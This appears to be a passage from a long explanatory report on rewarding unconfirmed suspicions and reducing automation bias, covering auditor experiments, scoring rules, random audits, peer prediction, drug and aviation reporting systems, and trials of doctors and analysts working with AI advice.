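| 50,000 | 49,999 | About 100,000 |

Almost everyone would accept 38 needless referrals to prevent one attack like this, but people would disagree about 100,000, since each referral could bring the police to the home of someone who had done nothing wrong. The Tumbler Ridge case can't show which row is closest to the truth.

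OpenAI's published figures don't show how often its staff raise a concern about a user or what happens next. Its *Trust & transparency* page says the company made 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, but doesn't say how many threats of violence the company reported to the police. The page also lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the same period. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 10 such requests in the second half of 2025, one of which led to disclosure. Both counts cover cases in which the authorities approached OpenAI, so they don't include concerns its staff raised themselves.

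A count of referrals would still leave out users whom OpenAI considered reporting but did not. To estimate how many of them later became violent, someone would have to follow up a sample, which would raise privacy problems. More lawsuits won't provide that number. Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in which the accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT, but that case also came to light because of the shooting.

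The Pentagon could answer the equivalent question about Minab more easily, because it has a list of what it struck. Investigators could pick 100 of the first day's targets at random and check whether the database described each one correctly. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 30 of the 1,000 targets, so they might want a larger sample. If the software keeps a log of its alerts, they could also compare targets that triggered an alert with those that didn't, to learn whether the alerts were useful.

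Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, he said, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of the US military's early use of AI targeting in Somalia, reports that civilian harm increased when the military introduced the technology and finds no evidence that AI reduced the harm. A study of a whole campaign is a better guide to AI's usual effect than a single disaster. But civilian harm can also rise because a military strikes more often or chooses different kinds of target, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

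## How can an institution reward a flag before it is confirmed?

Supervisors tend to rate a justified inquiry lower when it finds nothing. In three experiments with auditors and accounting students, Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer found that consistently rewarding such inquiries seemed to help, but a single reward could make auditors less sceptical afterwards.

The working paper *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* describes the first experiment, in which 112 audit seniors at an international accounting firm each read a case. In the case, they had questioned a client's depreciation figures, run extra tests, strained relations with the client and gone over budget, all without finding a misstatement. Half then learned that their manager had rated this work "Exceeded Expectations". The others got "Met Expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward. All then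 reviewed a division whose reported sales had grown by 9% although other measures, such as its number of customers, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%.

Among seniors without a reward, 35% wanted more work on the sales figures when the other measures had fallen by 1%, and 70% did when those measures had fallen by 41%. Among rewarded seniors, the size of the fall made almost no difference, and only 44% wanted more work after the largest one. The rewarded seniors had noticed the discrepancy and, like the others, thought it more serious when the fall was larger, but they were less inclined to act on it. After the largest fall, 53% of them planned to mention it to their manager, compared with 79% of the seniors without a reward.

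The researchers think the seniors saw the reward as a lucky gain. A high rating for fruitless work was better than they expected and would lift them above their peers, so they did not want to risk it on another inquiry that would probably find nothing. In NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, Brazel says they "decided to quit while they were ahead". Consistent with this, seniors who thought such ratings would put them higher in their class were less likely to ask for more work.

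The evidence for a harmful effect is weaker than the press release implies. The working paper found no overall difference in scepticism between rewarded and unrewarded seniors, only a 26-point gap when the warning sign was severe. With about 18 people in each of the six groups, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from roughly −5 to +57 points.

The second experiment supports this explanation. Its 36 professional auditors reacted as the seniors had, but its 52 graduate students in accounting became more likely to follow up warning signs after a reward. The students weren't surprised to receive credit for a fruitless inquiry, which suggests that auditors learn at work not to expect it. In the third experiment, half of 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported such inquiries, and this produced a larger increase in scepticism. Students have never had to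 justify going over budget, so professionals may need more convincing. If a bank starts rewarding fruitless inquiries, the first few rewards will probably have little effect.

There is some evidence that consistent rewards work on professionals too. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) gave practising auditors red flags from a data tool and found that consistent rewards made them more sceptical, but not when the tool had a high rate of false positives. That is discouraging for the bank, where about 94% of even a good analyst's flags are wrong. The auditors' response may also have been sensible, if missing a real problem would not have done much harm.

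### Which supervisors reward scepticism?

Junior staff can be rewarded consistently only if their supervisors are consistent, so Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also studied which supervisors give rewards. NC State's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors* describes how 127 auditors who evaluate junior staff rated a junior whose justified inquiry had found an innocent explanation. The researchers then compared the ratings with 19 facts about the supervisors.

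Three of these factors were strongly associated with higher ratings. Supervisors who gave higher ratings tended to suspend judgement until they had seen the evidence. They had received credit for their own scepticism, or expected their audit partner to approve of it in this case, and they had worked in a culture of consultation, where junior and senior staff were used to asking each other questions.

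With 19 characteristics to test, about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The working paper found no effect of a sceptical personality, but the published version reports one as a main result. Expected approval from superiors and experience of consultation appear in both versions, so they are the safer findings. Even these are correlations, and people who like consulting may choose firms that encourage it.

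Consultation also has to involve more than discussing the case, because such a discussion did not remove the outcome effect in the 2016 experiment. A supervisor who has spent years in a team where people raise doubts freely may have learned how often following up a doubt reveals no problem. The working paper suggests teaching this directly, because firms usually train auditors in scepticism using cases that contain a misstatement. About a quarter of the seniors in the first experiment had never found a material misstatement in their careers.

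### Grading the reasons without the result

A bank can judge a flag on its reasons by hiding the result of the inquiry from whoever grades it. When an analyst flags a furniture importer, for example, she writes down what she saw, how likely she thinks a problem is and which check would settle the matter. At the end of the year, a reviewer from another team grades her reasons using the file as it stood on the day she raised the flag.

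A reviewer who grades a flag without knowing what the inquiry found can't be swayed by the result. Brazel and colleagues tried a different remedy without success. They gave some seniors an explanatory note, but those seniors also knew the result. No senior in those experiments graded blind, so the experiments don't show whether blind grades are any good.

The reviewer should also grade some accounts that the analyst saw and did not flag. Otherwise analysts are never marked down for failing to flag an account, and those who want a good record will flag only the cases that are easiest to justify.

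Blind grading favours people who write well. An analyst may be right to distrust a customer and still struggle to explain why. The bank can check for this bias by comparing the grades with the results once the grades are final. Suppose the reviewer sorts the analyst's 212 flags into a stronger half and a weaker half, and nine of the 12 real problems are in the stronger half. That would suggest the grades help predict which flags are right. But a split at least that good would happen about 7% of the time if the reviewer had sorted the flags by tossing a coin, so the bank would want several years of grades, or grades for several analysts, before relying on them.

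### Scoring stated probabilities

If the analyst attaches a probability to each flag, the bank can score that probability instead of marking her right or wrong. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability she stated and *o* is 1 if there was a problem and 0 if there was none. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and lower is better on both measures.

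Suppose six of 100 flags reveal a real problem. One analyst gave each flag a 6% chance of doing so. Another insisted that her flagged accounts were no worse than any others, so she gave each one the base rate of 0.2%.

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **6%** | 0.056 | 0.23 |
| **0.2%** | 0.060 | 0.37 |

The first analyst wins on both measures although 94 of her flags came to nothing. Her Brier score is

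$$0.06 \times (1 - 0.06)^2 + 0.94 \times (0 - 0.06)^2 \approx 0.056$$

An honest analyst does best on average under either rule. If the true chance of a problem is *q*, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

She cannot control the first term, and the second is zero only when she states *q*. The rule also penalises her much more for overconfidence than for reporting a weak doubt. If the suspected problem turns out not to exist, a flag at 6% adds 0.0036 to her total, while a flag at 60% adds 0.36.

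Rare events make the scores very noisy. If ten flags each have a 6% chance of a problem, there is a 54% chance that none reveals one, and the analyst who said 0.2% then gets the better score. The bank would need about 270 flags with the Brier score, or about 125 with the logarithmic penalty, to expect a gap of two standard errors between the two analysts' scores. Distinguishing an accurate analyst who says 6% from one who says 3% would take 800 to 1,000 flags. The logarithmic penalty needs fewer flags because it is very harsh on anyone who calls a real problem nearly impossible. But this also means that one surprise can ruin a good analyst's record, and a stated probability of zero brings an infinite penalty if there is a problem.

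An analyst who raises ten flags a year won't raise enough in her career for her scores to mean much. The bank could pool a whole team's flags and check whether the concerns given a 6% chance of being right prove right 6% of the time, so that supervisors would at least know how seriously to take them. It could also ask analysts for probabilities on every account in a shared sample, which gives more data and stops them from improving their scores by choosing easy cases.

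As *Collective Revelation* notes, scoring rules work only if someone observes the outcome. If investigators miss half of the real problems, an analyst who wants a good score should state the probability that they will find a problem, which is half the probability that one exists. If her supervisor investigates only her strongest flags, her weak ones are never scored. Choosing some flags at random for investigation, whatever their stated probability, would allow weak flags to be scored, but she would still have a reason to understate the probability of a problem.

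### Auditing accounts that nobody flagged

Scores for flags don't cover the accounts the analyst let through. To assess those, the bank has to investigate some accounts that the model approved and she did not flag, chosen at random so that nobody's suspicions affect the sample. The bank can then combine these audits with the results of her flags to estimate the base rate and, from that, her lift.

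The rarity of bad accounts also makes the base rate hard to estimate. If it is 0.2%, 1,000 audits drawn from everything the model cleared would find about two bad accounts, with a 13.5% chance of finding none. If they find exactly two, the true base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. An analyst with a confirmation rate of 5.7% could then have a lift as low as 8 or well over 200. Even a lift of 8 would show that she does much better than chance, which may be all her supervisor needs to know.

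Audits drawn only from unflagged accounts find even fewer bad ones. In the worked example, the analyst has already flagged 12 of the 20 bad accounts, so eight remain among the 9,788 unflagged accounts, and 1,000 audits would find 0.8 of them on average. She deserves credit for how few remain, but the bank would understate the base rate if it left out the ones she caught.

Audits are also expensive. At the costs used throughout, 1,000 random audits waste 998 and avoid a loss of 198, for a net cost of 800, which is most of what the analyst's flags earn the bank from a pile of 10,000. The bank could spread the audits over several years, or audit riskier types of account more often and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. The audits check the model as well as the analyst, since only they reveal problems that both missed.

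*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that spot checks can also motivate people to look carefully. Its main example is a class in which students grade each other's essays. A teaching assistant grades a few of the same essays. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those and a fixed reward on the rest. They don't know in advance which essays the assistant will grade, so if the reward for agreeing is large enough, their best strategy is to read every one. Wright and others had used such a system in a large class for three years and reported that it worked well.

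The bank couldn't copy this scheme directly, because rewarding agreement with auditors would reward analysts for not flagging accounts. An analyst who never flags anything would agree with a perfect auditor on 99.8% of accounts, while the analyst in the worked example would agree on only 97.9% because of her 200 false alarms. The bank would have to weight each error by the harm it does. Since audits turn up so few bad accounts, it might also slip some old, proven laundering cases into her pile, but it would have to leave those out when it calculates the base rate.

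### Paying for reports when no outcome will be known

Some doubts are never resolved, no matter how many audits the bank pays for. Peer prediction is a family of methods that reward a report by comparing it with other people's reports instead of with the truth. In the simplest version, two people judge the same case separately and both earn a bonus if they agree. Better versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, so two people who always say "fine" earn nothing.

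Suppose two analysts, both as skilled as the one in the worked example, review the same 10,000 accounts. If their errors are unrelated, they will both flag about 11 of the same accounts, compared with the four or five expected by chance. About seven of the 11 would be bad, a far higher share than the 5.7% for one analyst's flags. In practice, the same innocent oddities often mislead both analysts, so the true share would be lower, but a second independent flag would still make an account much more likely to be bad.

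Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The information part of the score for an answer *k* is

$$\log \frac{\text{actual share who gave answer } k}{\text{predicted share who would give it}}$$

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 20% of analysts doubt an account and the group predicted 10%, each doubter scores log 2, or 0.69, while each person who saw no problem scores −0.12. A minority can therefore beat the majority. Honesty pays in theory because a person's own doubt is evidence that others may share it. She expects more doubters than her colleagues do, so she expects doubt to be surprisingly common.

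In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, and people whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores falsely claimed to recognise fewer of them. However, these people were reporting a private fact without first seeing a model's answer, whereas the bank's analysts all see the model's verdict before they answer.

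That shared verdict can turn the reward for reporting a doubt into a penalty. Suppose "cleared" persuades most doubters to keep quiet, so that only 5% of analysts report a doubt, while the group still predicts 10%. Each remaining doubter scores −0.69. If colleagues foresee the silence and predict 5%, the doubters score zero. Prelec's method also needs a very large group to guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, and few banks would ask even three analysts to review the same account.

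Ordinary peer prediction has a similar weakness. Suppose the screen also showed a risk score for each cleared account, and the two analysts stopped reading files and just flagged the 5% with the highest scores. They would flag the same 500 accounts, 475 more than the 25 they would have in common by chance. When they worked honestly, their surplus was about seven, so a scheme that pays for surplus agreement would pay them about 70 times as much for copying the screen.

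Gao and colleagues prove that when everyone can see the same easy signal, no method that relies only on people's reports, without knowing how their signals are related, can guarantee that honest work pays everyone at least as well as coordinating on that signal. This holds even if the signal is worthless, such as the length of an essay. They also describe mixed evidence from experiments, in which some groups reported truthfully and another colluded on uninformative answers.

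One defence is to compare only cases on which the shared signal was the same. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed such a score to catch online workers who get their answers from a language model. It takes the form

$$\sum_{z} \Pr(z)\,\big[\Pr(\text{agree on the same case} \mid z) - \Pr(\text{agree on different cases} \mid z)\big]$$

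where *z* is the model's answer. Two people who copy the model agree completely on cases with the same *z*, whether or not they are looking at the same case, so the difference is zero. In the example, the copying analysts would both flag every account in the top 5%, which is exactly what chance would predict within that group. The honest analysts would keep a small positive score.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on human judgements of 3,459 social media comments and 10,461 pairs of AI answers, after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. On the pairs, it ranked a real worker above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. On judgements of toxicity, it did so 91% of the time, compared with 89%. The method worked well against simple copying, but the researchers could not guarantee that it would deter someone who did the work and then combined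 her own answer with the model's.

An analyst who drops her doubts when she sees "cleared" is blending in this way. Zhang and colleagues had to guess which model the workers had used, but the bank knows exactly what was on each analyst's screen. If that is the only easy signal the analysts share, Zhang and colleagues' theory implies that she can't raise her expected score by blending it in. But analysts share many other easy signals, such as a customer's country or an answer from an outside chatbot, and the bank can't list them all.

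Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a different defence, described in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), which also pays careful people for predicting what careless people would report. Another variant could score written reasons using the method in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which gives an answer credit if it helps a language model predict another participant's answer. But two analysts who both paraphrased the bank's own software would earn a lot of credit, because each answer would help the model predict the other.

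Random audits seem a better choice than peer prediction. Gao and colleagues proved that spot checks with a fixed reward for unchecked cases needed fewer trusted evaluations than spot checks combined with any applicable peer-prediction method they knew of. Overlapping reviews may still help decide which flags to investigate first.

### Recording suspicions before proof

Drug regulators and aviation authorities have collected unconfirmed concerns for decades. They mostly avoid the problem of rewarding individual flags by expecting very little of each one.

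Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, so that doctors could report side effects of medicines on suspicion alone. Regulators search the reports for a signal, meaning information that suggests a new or poorly understood link between a drug and a harm and justifies a closer look. In the European Union, regulators check whether the evidence behind a signal is sound, decide how urgent the signal is and assess it. The result may be a warning on the label, a further study or no action, and the doctor is not penalised if no action follows.

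A common way to find signals is the proportional reporting ratio,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

where *a* is the number of reports that link this drug to this harm, *b* is the number that link it to other harms, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) tried it on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain, looking for pairs with at least three reports and a ratio of at least two, along with a test for chance. They found 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that regulators already recognised, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further evaluation. The high share of known side effects is good evidence that a pile of individually unproved suspicions contains real information.

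A bank could treat unconfirmed flags the same way. Suppose that six of 40 flags on furniture importers mention payments from one small foreign bank, compared with 20 of 1,000 flags on other customers. That is 15% against 2%, a ratio of 7.5. Each of the six analysts may have had grounds for only a weak doubt, but together their flags give investigators a reason to examine those payments. The ratio compares flags with other flags, not with the number of customers, so it can also rise because a news story has made everyone nervous about that bank.

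Welcoming suspicions doesn't ensure that people report them. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Filling in a form takes time, and a busy doctor may see little benefit in doing it.

Aviation offers pilots a more tangible reward for reporting problems. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, but the warning stayed within United. Since 1976, NASA has run a national system for such reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty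 from the regulator, unless the event involved an accident or a crime. The pilot earns this protection by filing the report, whether or not anyone confirms a hazard.

Pilots, controllers and others now file roughly 100,000 reports a year, so the incentive seems to work. The number of accidents these reports have prevented is much harder to estimate, because flying has become safer for many other reasons over the same period. Pilots who report their own mistakes may avoid punishment, whereas an analyst who flags a customer has no punishment to avoid unless her employer has created one.

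### Crying wolf

All of these methods make flagging more attractive to the person who does it, so they may produce too many flags. In the deviation-cost model, a bonus of *b* for every flag lowers an unpenalised analyst's threshold from 1% to (1 − *b*)%. A bonus equal to the cost of one needless inquiry lowers it to zero, so she flags everything. The safe reward only cancels an existing penalty. If she loses 9 in standing for an unconfirmed flag, a credit worth 9 for each justified but unconfirmed flag brings her threshold back to 1%.

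Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf**”*, worked out how excessive reporting destroys information, using banks that report suspicious transactions to the government. A bank in his model sees a signal that is right with probability *δ*, and it can only report a transaction or not. The government fines it for failing to report a transaction that later proves to be laundering, but never for reporting a legitimate one. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, the bank reports when

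$$\beta\, I\, F > k$$

where *β* is the probability of laundering given the signal, *I* is the chance that investigators catch laundering it didn't report, *F* is the fine and *k* is the cost of a report.

Suppose 0.2% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a suspicious signal then has a 1.8% chance of being laundering, and one with a reassuring signal has a chance of about 0.02%. Over a wide range of fines, the bank reports only the suspicious transactions, so the government learns that a reported transaction is nine times as likely as usual to be laundering. But once the fine reaches about 80 times the smallest one that produces any reports, the bank reports every transaction, and the government learns nothing from the reports about which ones are suspicious.

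Takáts thought this was happening in the United States, where fines and reports had risen while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. Prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would consider how each report dilutes the others. A bank could similarly limit how many urgent flags each analyst can raise in a month, although a strict limit could silence an analyst who happens to get many urgent cases.

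His argument depends on reports not indicating how strong each doubt is. If every flag came with an honest probability, investigators could start with the 25% doubts and ignore the 0.02% ones, and extra flags would take little time beyond filing and sorting. The scoring rules would help with this, even if they are too noisy to rank individual analysts, because they penalise anyone who labels weak doubts as strong ones.

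Evidence from Italy also suggests that pressure to report need not ruin the reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks then filed more reports, mainly when the inspection led to action against them, and the increase included high-quality reports as well as poor ones. The researchers all worked for the Bank of Italy or its financial intelligence unit, so they were assessing their own institution's inspections. The authorities may also have inspected banks that were going to improve anyway.

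When the Italian inspectors found a suspicious transaction that a bank had not reported, they first asked the bank to explain why, and proposed a penalty only if its reasons were inadequate. This is close to judging a decision not to report by the reasons for it, although the inspectors did not work blind. Gara and colleagues also cite a comparison by Unger and van Waarden, who found that a move to risk-based rules improved the information in Dutch banks' reports but only increased the number of American reports. They attributed the difference to Dutch supervisors' preference for educating banks over punishing them. These studies measure what banks send to the authorities, so they can't show whether analysts inside the banks raised more doubts or managers passed more of them on.

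## How can work be arranged so that experts judge independently?

Better rewards encourage an analyst to report doubts she already has, but they don't help her form them. If her screen shows "cleared" before she opens the file, she may believe it or stop looking. Her employer can change what she sees, when she sees it and how often she meets a bad case. Researchers have tested several such changes, but rarely on automated approvals.

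### Judging before seeing the model's verdict

The most direct way to keep an expert's judgement independent is to have her record it before she sees the model's output. Her employer can then also measure how often the model changes her mind.

Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision so that people think it through. In an early test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) asked 199 people online to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to decide first, ask for the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. People who saw the suggestion immediately followed 64% of its wrong suggestions, compared with 48% for the others.

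The three forcing designs did equally well, so deciding first had no clear advantage over a delay. None of them raised accuracy across all the meals. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses. For the findings on which radiologists were expected to disagree least, the results were:

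| | AI shown immediately | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy when the AI was right** | 96% | 94% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 62% | 66% |
| **Share missed of the findings the AI missed** | 27% | 25% |
| **False alarms when the AI correctly found nothing** | 4% | 6% |

The first two rows imply that judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. In the last two rows, which are the closest to an automated approval, judging first hardly helped radiologists catch what the AI missed. With 19 radiologists, all of these differences could be due to chance.

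A larger trial also found no clear advantage in having doctors answer before they see the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, gave 70 American doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, which rose to 82% when they revised their answers after seeing the analysis. The 3-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

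This trial provides little evidence about how well doctors resist bad advice. The AI scored 87% on its own and the researchers planted no errors, so doctors would generally have gained by following it more closely. The result is a good reason not to assume that judging first improves decisions when the model is usually right.

The order affected the AI too. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list then included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, so a hospital should give the model only the case. The bank already keeps analysts' opinions out of its model's scores, because the model scores accounts before an analyst sees them.

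Committing to an answer early can also entrench an error. Changing a recorded answer means admitting a mistake, and people tend to interpret new evidence as support for what they already think. The radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people solving puzzles. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer fell by 42%, even after adjusting for which answers were right.

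Agreement from a machine can make this worse. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from two AIs. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. An analyst who sees nothing wrong in a launderer's file and then learns that the model cleared it is in a similar position, and having judged first gives her no reason to look again.

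The bank would also have to reorganise its work. An analyst given a pile labelled "cleared accounts" knows the model's verdict before she opens a file, so the bank would need to mix in accounts that the model had not cleared. The extra time may be modest. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes per case in either order, although those who followed the answer-first instructions took about a minute and a half longer. But an analyst who now skips most of her files would have to start opening them, which is the main drawback and probably also the main benefit. Recording a first judgement may also affect her legal position, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read a scan before seeing the AI's result.

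### Showing how reliable the model is

A reliability cue indicates how far an expert should trust the model, either in general or on a particular case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds together in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a numerical rating and coloured light for each recommendation.

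According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rate their confidence in each recommendation and the system averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only at 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That score combines the correct and faulty recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the cues also made physicians reject good advice. This matters because half of the recommendations were wrong. If the cues didn't change scores on the correct recommendations, they raised scores on the faulty ones by about 15 points. If they lowered scores on the correct ones by 5 points, they raised scores on the faulty ones by about 20. In that second case, the same effects would lower the average score by nearly 5 points with a model that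 is wrong in one case in 100. The registration includes a plan to compare the effect across the different lights, which could help to settle whether the cues made physicians reject good advice.

Physicians may also have deferred to the lights instead of to ChatGPT, because a physician can follow a red light without finding the error herself. Other language models may easily spot a planted error but share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, in which case a green light would add false reassurance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) describes a study in which showing clinicians the AI's certainty improved their diagnoses overall but worsened them when the AI was highly certain. Most of the bank's cleared accounts would presumably get a green light.

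Lowering someone's opinion of a model may not stop them from following its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed its advice in 61% of the final trials.

### Withholding the verdict when the model is unsure

McLaughlin and Spiess argue that an algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation, even though this discards information. An approval gives the expert some information about the case, but it also exposes her to a penalty if she disagrees. When the model is very uncertain, its approval contains little information, but the penalty is just as large.

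This version of their example is adapted to approvals. The model has a risk signal *M* and the expert has a separate signal *H*. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the probability of a problem is (*M* + *H*)/2. A missed problem and a needless flag each carry a loss of 1, so she should flag when *M* + *H* is above 1. The model approves the case when *M* is below 0.5. If she bears an extra loss of 1 for needlessly flagging an approved case, she flags it only when *M* + *H* is above 1.33. If she sees neither the model's score nor its verdict, she relies on *H* alone and flags when it is above 0.5.

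| | Model almost undecided (*M* = 0.45) | Model confident (*M* = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| **She should flag when *H* is above** | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| **She flags, if she sees the approval, when *H* is above** | 0.88 | Never flags |
| **She flags, if she sees nothing, when *H* is above** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Average avoidable loss if she sees the approval** | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| **Average avoidable loss if she sees nothing** | 0.001 | 0.080 |

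Silence removes nearly all of the avoidable loss in the undecided case but makes that loss 16 times as large in the confident case. If she faced no penalty for disagreeing, silence could only make her decisions worse.

The same researchers tested silence in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, told participants which job each imaginary applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. The share of correct decisions was:

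| Algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| **No algorithm** | 69.5% |
| **Advice on everyone, chosen to be right as often as possible** | 76.2% |
| **Silence on some personality types** | 78.8% |
| **Advice on everyone, designed for the jobs that people found hard to judge** | 81.6% |

Withholding advice helped, but advice aimed at people's weaknesses helped more. The game had no penalty for disagreeing, so it doesn't test the argument about penalties for deviating. Participants were also told exactly how their algorithm worked, and the results were largely inconclusive among the 376 who misunderstood it.

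A model can help experts without showing them its answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy on the questions the model got right but not on those it got wrong. Helping people with parts of a question, without showing them the model's answers, did not have this uneven effect. When the model has low confidence about an account, the bank's software could summarise the transfers and leave out the model's verdict.

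The bank must also make sure that an account isn't approved by default when the model gives no verdict. Otherwise an inattentive analyst will let it through as before. The account has to wait until she decides, and the extra work for analysts limits how many accounts can go without a verdict from the model.

### Hiding known bad cases among the approvals

Airport screeners face an extreme form of the analyst's problem, because hardly any bags contain a weapon. Many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener soon finds out whether she caught the fake threat, and the software records the result.

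The method is a response to evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that rarity mainly made people need more evidence before reporting a target, while their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed much the same.

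Wolfe and colleagues confirmed the effect in 2013 with 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who detected threats better when threats were common. After a short session with feedback, in which half of the bags contained a threat, the screeners also did better when threats were rare.

At the bank, 20 of the 10,000 cleared accounts are bad. Adding 184 old laundering cases would raise the share of bad accounts from 0.2% to 2% and increase the analyst's workload by less than 2%. It would also let the bank estimate her hit rate, which can't be calculated from her ordinary flags. If she flagged 60% of the added cases, her true hit rate on cases like these would probably be between 53% and 67%. If she reviewed one such pile a year, her supervisor would also see about 122 confirmed successes annually instead of about 12.

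The added cases have to be realistic. Launderers that the bank's model caught may be easier to spot than those it misses, so using them could make an analyst's score too high. Past cases that the model wrongly cleared are better, but they are scarce and don't represent launderers whom nobody has caught. Analysts may also learn to recognise the added cases. The bank should tell analysts that it uses such cases, and remove any they flag before investigators waste time on them.

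The airport evidence is limited too. The screeners improved after seeing many threats in a short time, whereas projection software shows them only occasionally. They also had no model classifying bags as safe. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got banned items through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners there already worked with projected threats. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, not only the X-ray machines, but they suggest that the software does not ensure that screeners catch threats.

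### Explaining the model's reasons

An explanation often makes a model more persuasive without helping the expert notice bad reasoning, as it should. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people who saw an explanation with the AI's suggestion followed the suggestion 64% of the time when it was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four interfaces that presented an AI's advice in simpler or richer ways. Between the first interface and the last, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People accepted more of both correct and wrong advice, so the richer interface was useful only to the extent that the AI was usually right.

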